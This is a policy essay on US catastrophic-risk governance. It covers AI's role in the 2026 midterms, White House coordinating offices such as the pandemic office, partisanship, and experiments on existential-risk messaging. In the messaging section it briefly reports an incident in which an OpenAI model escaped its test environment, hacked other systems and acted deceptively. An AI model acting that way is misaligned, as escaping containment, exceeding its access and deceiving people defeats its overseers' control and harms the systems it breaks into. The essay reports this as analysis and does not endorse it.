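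AI fits this pattern less well, because it had become a prominent political issue by 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cited an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

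Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. A survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

The 56% figure is consistent with this because a voter can call several issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. The NBC question also combined AI with data centers, so it doesn't separate voters who were thinking about catastrophe from those thinking about a construction site nearby.

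Data centers did move votes. Gage counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. In a separate poll reported by EconoTimes, 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities against local ones. A data center is a visible project in a known place, and residents can vote on it before anyone builds it. An AI catastrophe has none of those features, so the results fit the view that voters respond most to what they can see.

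Unlike catastrophic risk in general, AI also has organized groups on both sides. Political action committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, and $44.4 million of that came from groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. All 11 candidates targeted by two of the populist groups lost. Many candidates lost in a Democratic landslide, which makes these defeats weaker evidence of the groups' influence, but politicians may still take them as a warning.

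The 2026 elections are therefore evidence against the claim that prevention never wins votes. A hazard can become politically important before it causes a catastrophe if it already affects people's lives and somebody pays to keep it in the news. Supervolcanoes and asteroids are unlikely to meet either condition.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, although the president would have to sign it. Such a law would respond to concern from voters and campaign groups. It would not require anyone to compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, and no similar campaign is asking Congress for that.

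## Why agencies and presidents resist a coordinator

If Congress created an office for catastrophic risk, federal departments might not cooperate with it, and the president might not staff it. Departments guard their budgets, legal authority and access to the president, so they tend to accept a coordinator only if it can't tell them what to do. Presidents want to organize their own staff, and several have ignored or emptied offices that Congress placed in the White House.

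Resistance from either agencies or the president can leave a coordinator powerless, but the remedies differ. A law that protects an office from the president does not make departments cooperate with it. A White House adviser with the president's full support can overrule departments, but may be gone after the next election.

### Why weak designs are common

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that politicians and interest groups fight over an agency's design as hard as they fight over its goals. If opponents can't stop a new agency, they bargain for rules that hamper it. Its supporters expect to lose power one day, so they add rules that protect it from their successors but can also make it slow and rigid. Presidents, by contrast, want to be free to direct and reorganize the government, because voters hold them responsible for all of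 it.

Moe divided presidents' methods of controlling agencies into two groups, which Livermore (2022) summarizes in *Catastrophic Risk Review*. Centralization moves decisions from agencies to the White House, and politicization puts loyalists in charge of the agencies. Presidents have reason to dislike a coordinator that Congress designed and that answers partly to Congress, but neither method implies that they dislike coordinators in general.

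Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) applied similar ideas to national security agencies. Few interest groups care how these agencies are organized, and secrecy makes their work hard for legislators to follow, so presidents and existing departments do most of the designing. Catastrophic risk also lacks an organized constituency, so presidents and departments would probably shape an office for it too.

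One of Zegart's cases is the reorganization of the military after the Second World War. Navy leaders feared that a unified command would take away their aircraft and the Marines. They won a weak Joint Chiefs of Staff, in which the heads of the services gave advice as a group and each could insist on his own service's interests. The Navy also supported a National Security Council, partly as a check on the president. President Truman attended only 12 of its first 57 meetings, before the Korean War made the council more useful to him. Later presidents enlarged the council's staff and used it for their own purposes.

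But departments in 1947 had a lot to lose. An office of twenty people that only wrote assessments would threaten departments much less, so it might meet more indifference than opposition.

### Coordination without authority

The National Biosurveillance Integration Center in the Department of Homeland Security is supposed to combine other agencies' information and spot outbreaks early. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that partner agencies had given the center little of the data and few of the staff it needed. Six years later the center still had trouble getting data, and some partners doubted that its reports told them anything new.

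The partners were partly responsible for the problem they complained about, since a center without good data can't produce much that is new. But some of their reluctance to share data may have been reasonable. A health agency has to protect patients' records, and it may worry that outsiders will misread raw figures.

GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) examined a more senior arrangement, a steering committee of department heads that the Trump administration set up in 2018, led by the secretary of health and human services. GAO found that the agencies had started to list their programs but had not settled how to make joint decisions. Officials were unsure who would make the decision if closing a gap meant moving resources between agencies.

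An office for catastrophic risk would face that question constantly. One cabinet secretary can't order another to give up money, so a committee of equals will usually agree only on changes that take nothing from any member. But the strategy was still new when GAO studied it, so the gaps may have come more from inexperience than obstruction.

Covid-19 soon tested these arrangements. Livermore points out that different agencies were responsible for tracking the virus, developing vaccines and distributing supplies, while states and cities made many of the other decisions. He thinks the lack of a single agency with a clear duty to prepare probably contributed to the poor response. A former government official told NOTUS in 2026 that agencies sometimes find it hard to coordinate on their own and that "somebody needs to break the tie".

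The clause protecting FEMA's authority in the 2022 Act suggests that departments also bargain over their authority before a law passes. By the time a coordinator starts work, the law may already rule out decisions that would upset any department.

### The weapons coordinator of 2007

In 2007, Congress tried to create a coordinator for another catastrophic threat, weapons of mass destruction. A law carrying out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission established a White House office to prevent the spread of these weapons and their use by terrorists. Its head, the United States coordinator, would advise the president, write a strategy, lead work across the agencies and oversee a combined budget for their programs. The president would choose the coordinator, but the Senate would have to confirm the choice.

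President George W. Bush left office in January 2009 without nominating anyone to the post that Congress had created. President Obama then gave Gary Samore, an arms control expert, a similar job on the National Security Council staff, which needed no Senate vote. No later president appears to have filled the post created by Congress either.

Moe's theory helps explain why Obama left the statutory post empty even though he clearly thought the work needed a coordinator. Senate confirmation takes time and lets senators extract promises. Confirmed officials also usually testify before Congress, while a president's personal staff usually don't. Obama avoided both confirmation and the usual testimony by putting the coordinator on the council staff.

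The country therefore had a coordinator in those years, but the job and its powers over agencies' budgets depended on the president's wishes. The same could happen with an office for catastrophic risk. A president who cared about the subject might appoint a trusted adviser and leave the official post vacant.

### The pandemic office from 2022 to 2024

OPPR, the White House pandemic office, is a more recent test, and it worked for a while. Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington, and Richard Burr, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote the bill that created it after the mistakes of the Covid-19 response. Their bill avoided the confirmation problem by letting the president appoint the director without Senate approval.

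On paper the director has considerable standing. The U.S. Code makes the director the president's principal adviser on pandemic policy, charged with "providing strategic direction to the heads" of the agencies involved. The director sits on the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The 2022 law also made the director co-chair of the federal body that plans for vaccines, drugs and other medical supplies, which previously had a single chair.

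Other parts of the statute give the director a more modest role, which is primarily to give advice. The director can borrow employees only if their agencies agree, and must avoid unnecessary duplication of other federal work. An agency that disliked the office's direction could refuse to lend it staff, and the director would have to ask the president to step in.

President Biden opened the office in July 2023, about seven months after signing the law. He chose Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, to lead it. The office took over from the White House teams on Covid-19 and mpox. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the administration called it "a permanent office".

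OPPR had no budget of its own. Friedrichs estimated that all its assigned work would cost about $6.8 million a year, or two cents per American, according to Goodman's 2025 CNN article *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*. Congress later added some money to the White House budget without reserving it for OPPR. Friedrichs said the full amount never came because Congress kept funding the government through stopgap measures. Other agencies lent OPPR its staff and kept paying them.

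The office probably had about 20 people at its peak. NOTUS reports a peak of 15 employees in 2024, Goodman reports about 20 people, and a former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, reports more than 20. Staff on loan came and went, so the NOTUS figure may come from a different month or leave some of them out.

Bird flu was the office's main test. After officials found the H5N1 virus in dairy cattle in March 2024, Friedrichs held daily calls with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration and other health agencies. The calls later fell to three a week, then one. Friedrichs said everyone on the calls heard the same facts and the reasons for each decision. The office also worked with the drug company Moderna on an H5N1 vaccine and wrote a playbook for responding to biological incidents.

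Goodman also credits OPPR with spending $2.8 billion on payments to dairy farmers, a milk testing program and other efforts. OPPR had no budget of its own, so the money almost certainly came through the agencies. If OPPR helped direct it, that would be a sign of real influence.

Nearly all these accounts come from people who ran the office or supported it, and they don't show how the outbreak would have gone without it. Still, they suggest that departments don't resist every coordinator. Agencies joined the calls and paid for the staff, perhaps because the president supported the office and the outbreak was already happening. It is harder to say whether they would have done as much for a danger nobody had yet seen.

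### How the office emptied

Donald Trump said during the 2024 campaign that he would probably disband the office. He told *Time* magazine that it was expensive and possibly wasteful because pandemics are hard to predict. In his first term he had closed a similar unit at the National Security Council. He therefore objected partly to the work itself, and a different legal design might not have changed his mind.

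President Trump could not legally abolish the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), and his January 20, 2025, order on the National Security Council listed its director as a member. But he appointed no director. Six staff members remained when he took office, according to Think Global Health, and the last of them had left by the end of June. One source told Goodman that agencies continued to meet about bird flu roughly twice a month. Goodman also found that the administration had shifted its attention to the price of eggs.

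OPPR had no director for almost a year and a half. Several news outlets, including CBS News, reported in February 2025 that Gerald Parker would head the office. Parker was a veterinarian and biosecurity expert who had once commanded the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, and public health experts, including Biden's former Covid-19 coordinator, welcomed the news. But Parker's post was senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the National Security Council, as Goodman and Think Global Health explain.

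Raj Panjabi, who had held a similar council post under Biden, saw advantages in this arrangement. He told Goodman that the council has a strong process for making policy and that its staff can use computer systems other offices can't. He also thought it was good to have one person in charge. Murray objected that Congress had deliberately made OPPR separate so that it would report to Congress.

The choice also affects what the public can learn, because people could request OPPR's records, while the law on presidential records shields those of the National Security Council. After the White House revived OPPR, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) asked the office for its plans and records of its meetings. A president who values confidential advice has a reason to prefer the council even if both would do the job equally well.

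Parker resigned in July 2025, after less than six months. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025) called the resignation a sign of "broader disarray". Katherine Eban, who reported the story, wrote that Parker had been "stymied" for months and that the council's biosecurity unit was down to one part-time staffer. Her summary appears in a blog post by hogvet51, *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*. The White House later closed a council unit for health security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That closure makes it hard to argue that the administration had simply moved OPPR's work somewhere better.

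### The revival of July 2026

A year later the country faced a record measles outbreak, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and a parasite in lettuce that sickened thousands. Ebola was also spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The White House put Sara Brenner in charge of OPPR that July. It also brought Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, back to the National Security Council.

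Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable but that two people were too few for the work. One former official thought the White House had picked Brenner because it wanted someone it could trust. That is close to what Moe meant by politicization, although every president wants to trust their close staff.

The White House said that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council shared the work. This division is reasonable in principle, because outbreaks raise foreign, security and domestic questions. But the councils are mainly meetings of senior officials with many other duties, so they need someone to prepare the options and check that agencies carry out the decisions.

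Some evidence favors the administration. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that the United States provided money for the new Ebola outbreak at least as fast as for earlier ones, so a government can evidently pay for an emergency quickly without a full pandemic office. It also concluded that the effects of reorganizing the government's response were still unknown.

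Preparation between emergencies went less well. The White House science office's guidelines on risky pathogen research were still overdue in July 2026. OPPR had helped finish similar policies under Biden, so its absence may have added to the delay, although scientific disagreement could also have contributed. OPPR's playbook went to the National Security Council in 2025, but former officials weren't sure whether anyone was following it.

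Brenner moved to the FDA at the end of November after only about five months at OPPR, and the administration announced no successor. Under the usual 210-day limit reported by ABC News, she could stay at the FDA until late June 2027. Idowu may still have been at the National Security Council, but KFF listed the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant in November.

OPPR collapsed when its staff left after a new president took over. The departments didn't cause the collapse, and had cooperated with the office a few months earlier. The case is good evidence that presidents can defeat an office Congress has created, but weaker evidence about whether departments resist a coordinator, because OPPR never tried to take money from a department.

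### Reviewing what agencies fail to do

Livermore describes a different gap, which would remain even if every department cooperated. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) already checks agencies' work across most of the government. Before issuing a major regulation, an agency estimates its costs and benefits and sends the proposal to OIRA, which can ask for changes. Courts may then examine the rule if someone sues.

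This process begins only when an agency proposes a rule. If an agency never writes one on dangerous pathogens, OIRA has nothing to review and nobody has to estimate the cost of not having it. Livermore argues that government inaction is more likely than government action to make catastrophic risks worse, so the usual review misses the decisions most likely to increase those risks.

The system would make sense if agencies always tried to do too much, because a reviewer would then only need to hold them back. Livermore doubts that they do. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets, but they don't earn more when their budgets grow, and expansion brings lawsuits and hostile hearings. Some appointees even want to shrink the agencies they run.

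Departments guard their territory but also neglect parts of it. Defending an existing program takes little effort and pleases the people who benefit from it, while taking on a new risk means more work and more blame if something goes wrong. An agency can therefore sensibly resist a coordinator without wanting to do the coordinator's job itself.

Livermore recognizes that agencies sometimes face pressure to act, either from presidents pursuing their own priorities or from criticism of officials who did nothing before a scandal such as the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. Catastrophic risks seldom produce either kind of pressure before it is too late. Some are also not clearly any agency's responsibility. Livermore gave AI as an example in 2022, although the Commerce Department has since set up a center for it.

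He proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review led by OIRA. The president would order agencies to identify these risks and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. These could include regulations, research funding and new laws. Members of the public could suggest risks and responses. After clearing the backlog, OIRA and the agencies would update the review regularly.

OIRA has done similar things on a smaller scale. Under George W. Bush, it sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" urging agencies to act, and one helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred possible improvements. Livermore considers these efforts useful but not overwhelming.

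In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) made a related proposal that would give agencies more of the work. Each relevant agency would send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the risks in its field and proposals for reducing them. He noted that about a third of regulations come from explicit orders by Congress and that most of the others are routine updates, which leaves agencies few occasions to take up a neglected danger. Making the plans public might create more occasions, because reporters and members of Congress could ask about the risks they describe. But agencies would be describing their own failures, so OIRA would need time and expertise to check the plans.

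Both proposals suit the president better than OPPR did. Congress created OIRA in 1980, and presidents of both parties have used it heavily because it helps them control agencies, so presidents evidently don't neglect every office that Congress puts in the White House. But a president could cancel a review begun by executive order as easily as start one. OIRA is also short of staff, and Livermore warns that it would need more money to take on the extra work.

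### What a statute could fix

Congress could deal with some of these problems by writing a better law than the one that created OPPR.

| Problem | What a law could do | What it could not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies won't lend staff | Give the office its own positions and authorize money for them | That Congress votes the money each year |
| Agencies withhold information | Require them to supply it by a deadline | That the information is complete or useful |
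| Nobody can settle disputes over money | Let the office review agencies' budgets before the president sends them to Congress | That the president takes its side |
| The president appoints no director | Name an official who takes over automatically | That this person has time or influence |
| Agencies ignore a risk | Require regular reports that explain why they have not acted | That they then act |

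Congress has given a coordinator real authority over departments before. In 1986 it made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the principal military adviser, in place of the chiefs as a group. It also generally required officers to serve in a joint post before they could become generals or admirals, which gave ambitious officers a reason to cooperate. These changes corrected much of the weakness the Navy had bargained for in 1947, but they came almost forty years later. The Armed Services Committees also had authority over everyone affected, whereas no committee would have authority over all the agencies that deal with catastrophic risks.

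Congress has a harder time binding presidents than agencies. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, another White House office that Congress created, can judge whether agencies' drug budgets are adequate, but President Clinton still cut its staff from 146 to 25 in 1993. The office survived and later grew again, so a permanent statute helped, but only once the White House wanted a larger office.

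Courts would probably not help much. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges order an agency to do something it has unlawfully failed to do, but Livermore calls this power "nearly a dead letter" because plaintiffs have to prove so much. The Supreme Court also held in 1992 that the act doesn't apply to the president. Anyone suing to force a president to appoint an OPPR director would need another legal basis and would have to show that the vacancy injured them personally.

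Congress could put the office in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, so that no president could leave it unstaffed. The office could still compare risks and criticize agencies' plans, but it could not direct agencies and might struggle to get intelligence about threats such as nuclear war. Those limits may be acceptable for an office whose main job is comparing risks. But an office meant to settle disputes between departments has to be close to the president, and Congress can't make a president listen to it.

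## Partisanship and the language of existential risk

A bill that one party regards as the other's project seldom gets 60 votes in the Senate. An office for catastrophic risk could be seen that way because talk of human extinction sounds partisan, because the hazards include climate change, or because legislators distrust the donors who fund much of the advocacy. The evidence suggests that climate change and disagreement over regulation matter more than the language.

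### Agreement in 2022

The 2022 Act shows that existential risk doesn't have to divide the parties. The bill, which put a definition of the term into law, had sponsors from both parties, and a Senate committee approved it by voice vote. The Senate report lists four Republicans at that meeting, James Lankford, Mitt Romney, Rick Scott and Josh Hawley, who disagreed about much else. A senator who strongly objected would probably have asked for a recorded vote.

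The committee's report included subjects that many Republicans dislike, listing "catastrophic climate change" and ecological collapse among current risks. It also cited the National Intelligence Council's 2021 Global Trends report, whose next edition the second Trump administration cancelled. The Act refers to "sudden and severe changes" to the climate. That phrase could describe the years after a supereruption as well as global warming, so legislators who disagreed about carbon emissions could all accept it.

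However, the bill would not have regulated anyone, and few voters or campaign donors had heard of it. Legislators may have agreed because they shared a view, or because nobody had given them a reason to disagree. Events after the subject attracted money and attention are a better test of which explanation is right.

### Effective altruism and the Bankman-Fried money

Much of that money came from people involved in effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) names the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord as its founders. Some members adopted longtermism and prioritized preventing disasters from AI, pandemics or nuclear war over more immediate causes. Neither effective altruism nor longtermism is inherently tied to one American party.

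Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's biggest donors. He funded Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that his brother Gabe directed. An appeal for donations, *Guarding Against Pandemics*, described the group's work as non-partisan and promised support for officials of both parties. But InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, calls it "left-leaning" and notes that its purpose was to secure the $30 billion that the Biden administration had proposed for pandemic prevention.

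According to The American Prospect, Gabe Bankman-Fried wanted the country to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. Although that isn't a left-wing goal, it depended on a Democratic spending bill. The journalist Theodore Schleifer, in a story excerpted by Election Law Blog, wrote that the campaign by Bankman-Fried and his brother had basically failed. The bill included nothing close to $30 billion, and Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat, then blocked it.

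The money also made Democrats suspicious. Carrick Flynn lost a 2022 Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon after running on a platform of economic growth and preparedness for pandemics and other disasters. Expensive television ads promoted him, but few locals had heard of him, and one called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). His critics seem to have objected to the source of the money rather than to pandemic preparedness.

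FTX collapsed in early November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Truthdig's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* described him as probably the most celebrated champion of longtermism before his fall. Peters and Portman had submitted the version of the 2022 Act without the interagency committee on October 11, about a month before the collapse, so the scandal can't explain the committee's removal.

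The scandal also didn't stop Congress from acting. The Act became law about six weeks after FTX failed, and the law creating OPPR, the White House pandemic office, followed six days later. OPPR came from the PREVENT Pandemics Act. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists that act among the bills on which the Bankman-Fried group had lobbied. It also lists a Republican senator's bill to pause some risky virus research, but doesn't show which side the group took.

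Bankman-Fried is now unpopular in both parties. *Sam Bankman-Fried's pardon bid faces bipartisan pushback in Congress* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, introduced a resolution against granting him clemency in June 2026. Longtermism has also drawn criticism on the left, including in the progressive site Truthdig and in New Humanist, which has linked the idea to Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Legislators of either party can therefore find a reason to distrust longtermist donors. This is awkward for advocates who depend on those donors, but it hasn't made catastrophic risk a Democratic cause.

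### The attack on AI "doomers"

The fight over AI began inside the technology industry. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in favor of faster technological progress. He had embraced effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters dismiss people who want to slow AI down as "decels" or "doomers", according to Techdirt.

By 2025 the Trump administration was making similar attacks. That November, David Sacks, an investor and the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of groups to a few donors. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, the organization of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan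 work and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns.

Sacks was right that a few rich donors paid for much of this work, but his claim that they created the public's distrust is much weaker. He pointed out that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States, but the two countries differ in many ways besides what American donors fund. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety, also found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If donors had created the distrust, existential risk would probably rank higher.

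Sacks was arguing about AI rules, but some of the same donors also fund work on other hazards. The American Prospect noted that Moskovitz's organization had supported efforts against pandemics and other catastrophic risks well before Covid-19. An office for all the hazards could therefore face opponents from the fight over AI, even if it spent little time on AI.

Sacks didn't speak for all conservatives. By April 2026 Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck had endorsed the same declaration on AI policy as Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reported on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, mainly in Republican-leaning states. Most respondents supported strong rules and penalties for AI companies.

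Conservative unease about AI also predates this alliance, as the title of a 2021 psychology paper, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, suggests. However, people who accept that AI is dangerous may not want the government to regulate it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republican and Democratic officials held fairly similar views of what AI would do, but Republicans were less willing to support regulation. The gap seemed to be narrowing, and by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported regulation too.

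### Two ways to read the 2024 assessment

Democrats and Republicans disagree about how dangerous climate change is. In a YouGov poll, 73% of Democrats but only 20% of Republicans expected to see catastrophic effects from it in their lifetime.

Both sides could find something to quote in the RAND study of 2024. Roger Pielke Jr., writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, praised the study and devoted most of his article to one conclusion, that climate change is not an existential risk. He quoted the researchers' observation that a global health catastrophe might mean the deaths of a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people. They knew of no published study suggesting that climate change could cause a single event that deadly. He also quoted their remark that climate activists' claims were "not necessarily grounded in objective assessment".

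Someone more worried about the climate could cite the same study's finding that the risk from severe climate change was rising. One passage Pielke quoted said only that "any one mechanism" of climate change might fall short of a global catastrophe, which leaves open whether several together could cause one. The RAND team also looked at harms other than deaths. Because the 2022 Act counts only human extinction as existential, Pielke could be right about existential risk without ruling out a lesser catastrophe.

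One article can't show how conservatives in general read the study. Pielke called climate change important and wrote that concern about it should not "overshadow these other risks", which is an argument for comparing hazards. Some Republicans might want a comparison because it could shift attention away from climate change, and some Democrats might resist it for the same reason.

Congress and RAND mostly avoided this conflict because the Act didn't require a ranking of the hazards and the researchers didn't produce one. A standing body would find that harder, because comparing hazards is the most useful thing it could do. Its staff would have to say whether additional money should go to climate change or pandemics, and one party would probably dislike the answer.

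### Experiments with different words

If the phrase "existential risk" were putting one party off, advocates could use another. No published experiment appears to have tested whether it does by describing the same catastrophic risk office in different words and comparing how Democrats and Republicans responded. The closest evidence comes from research on AI, climate change and people's views of extinction.

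Warnings about extinction can change what people believe, at least immediately after they read them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, such as bias and job losses. The researchers balanced their samples by ideology but did not break these results down by ideology.

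Such warnings are less effective at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, so its weakness was not confined to one party. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

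The method only ranks messages against one another, so people may still have found the existential ones fairly persuasive. Some of the researchers also work for the Seismic Foundation and favor campaigning on everyday harms. But one would not expect a group trying to frighten people about extinction to find that it makes a poor campaign message.

The difference between extinction and a lesser catastrophe may matter less to the public than to philosophers. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports studies of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to prevent human extinction but didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. Advocates might therefore lose little by talking about catastrophes instead of extinction.

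Appeals to future generations look more promising because they divide people less. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) combined four surveys of 3,558 Americans. Conservatives were less likely to feel responsible for reducing climate change, with a correlation of −0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. They were also less likely to feel responsible to future generations, but that correlation was only −0.21.

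The same researchers also tested a longtermist argument in an experiment with 3,175 people. One group read a 385-word passage from a book by MacAskill about why future people matter, while a control group wrote about their daily routines. The passage raised support for environmental policies by 0.15 points on a six-point scale but had no clear effect on donations to an environmental charity.

Syropoulos and colleagues suggested that such appeals could work across ideological lines. But only 469 participants were Republicans, about 80 in each of six groups, which was too few to reliably detect an effect that small among them.

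Changing the wording can also win support from one party and lose it from the other. Gainous and Merry found in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* that presenting climate change as a security problem had a positive effect on Republicans' views and a negative one on Democrats'. The version that emphasized dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect. Democrats might not react the same way to security arguments about pandemics or asteroids, but the finding gives sponsors reason to doubt that such language is neutral.

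More dramatic words may not help either. The USC Schaeffer Center's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* describes a survey of 5,137 Americans that compared "climate change" with alternatives such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". The alternatives did not increase people's sense of urgency or support for climate policies, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly.

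Examples and messengers may matter more than vocabulary. In July and August 2026 the polling firm Engagious had focus groups of liberals and conservatives use dials to record their reactions to messages on AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported that warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

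The second script replaced those warnings with an actual incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious found that this version was much more persuasive. Other parts of the script also changed, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement, and focus groups can't show how the whole country would react.

Conservatives in these groups preferred specific safety measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. That distrust could be a bigger problem for a catastrophic risk office than the phrase "existential risk". A sponsor may do better by describing the office's tasks, such as checking whether the country has enough spare transformers, than by choosing a different term for the risk.

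### The parties and AI at the end of 2026

Ordinary Democrats and Republicans largely agree about AI safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The table shows support for some of the measures.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control of AI | 87% | 82% |
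| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Authorizing the federal AI testing office | 67% | 66% |
| A formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| National security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |

Republicans were more supportive of security-related measures, with the widest gap on export controls. The survey included only about 340 Republicans, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The question on mandatory standards mentioned bioweapons and AI escaping human control, which may have raised support, although the survey also gave respondents arguments against many of the proposals. The results for the testing office are the most relevant here because they suggest that about two thirds of voters in each party can accept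 a federal body for one catastrophic risk.

The Trump administration has also moved toward accepting oversight. On September 29, 2026, the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence," according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The word had long been common among people who worried about AI taking control. Its official adoption by a Republican White House is further evidence that the words are not the main obstacle.

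Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, and the administration may have wanted it partly to head off a stricter law. Still, it is a large shift from Sacks's dismissal of AI worries as propaganda less than a year earlier.

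Some on the left want to go much further. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In the June survey, voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.

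The main disagreement is now over how much the government should force companies to do. Even that doesn't divide the parties neatly, since some Republicans still oppose regulation and some Democrats would settle for testing. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that AI will lead the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Democratic committee chairs will be able to schedule votes on AI bills that Republican chairs might have left alone. To become law, the bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and either the president's approval or enough votes to override a veto.

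### From AI to the other hazards

So far this shift has mainly helped proposals that deal only with AI, such as the accord, its task force and the proposed department. People who agree on AI rules also have different reasons, including fears for jobs or children, distrust of large technology companies and worry about China. None of these concerns would lead them to support an office that also studies other risks, such as supervolcanoes.

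Trippenbach and colleagues offer a more hopeful argument, though only about AI. They think public pressure over everyday harms could lead to testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this with the way separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". By the same logic, an AI office could grow into something broader. It would already need some expertise in biology to judge whether AI could help someone make a weapon, and some in nuclear security if the armed forces used AI in command systems.

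But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that reform could stop at narrow fixes, such as age limits for chatbots. An AI office could stall in the same way. It would have little reason to study natural pandemics or asteroids, and once it existed, legislators might feel they had dealt with catastrophic risk.

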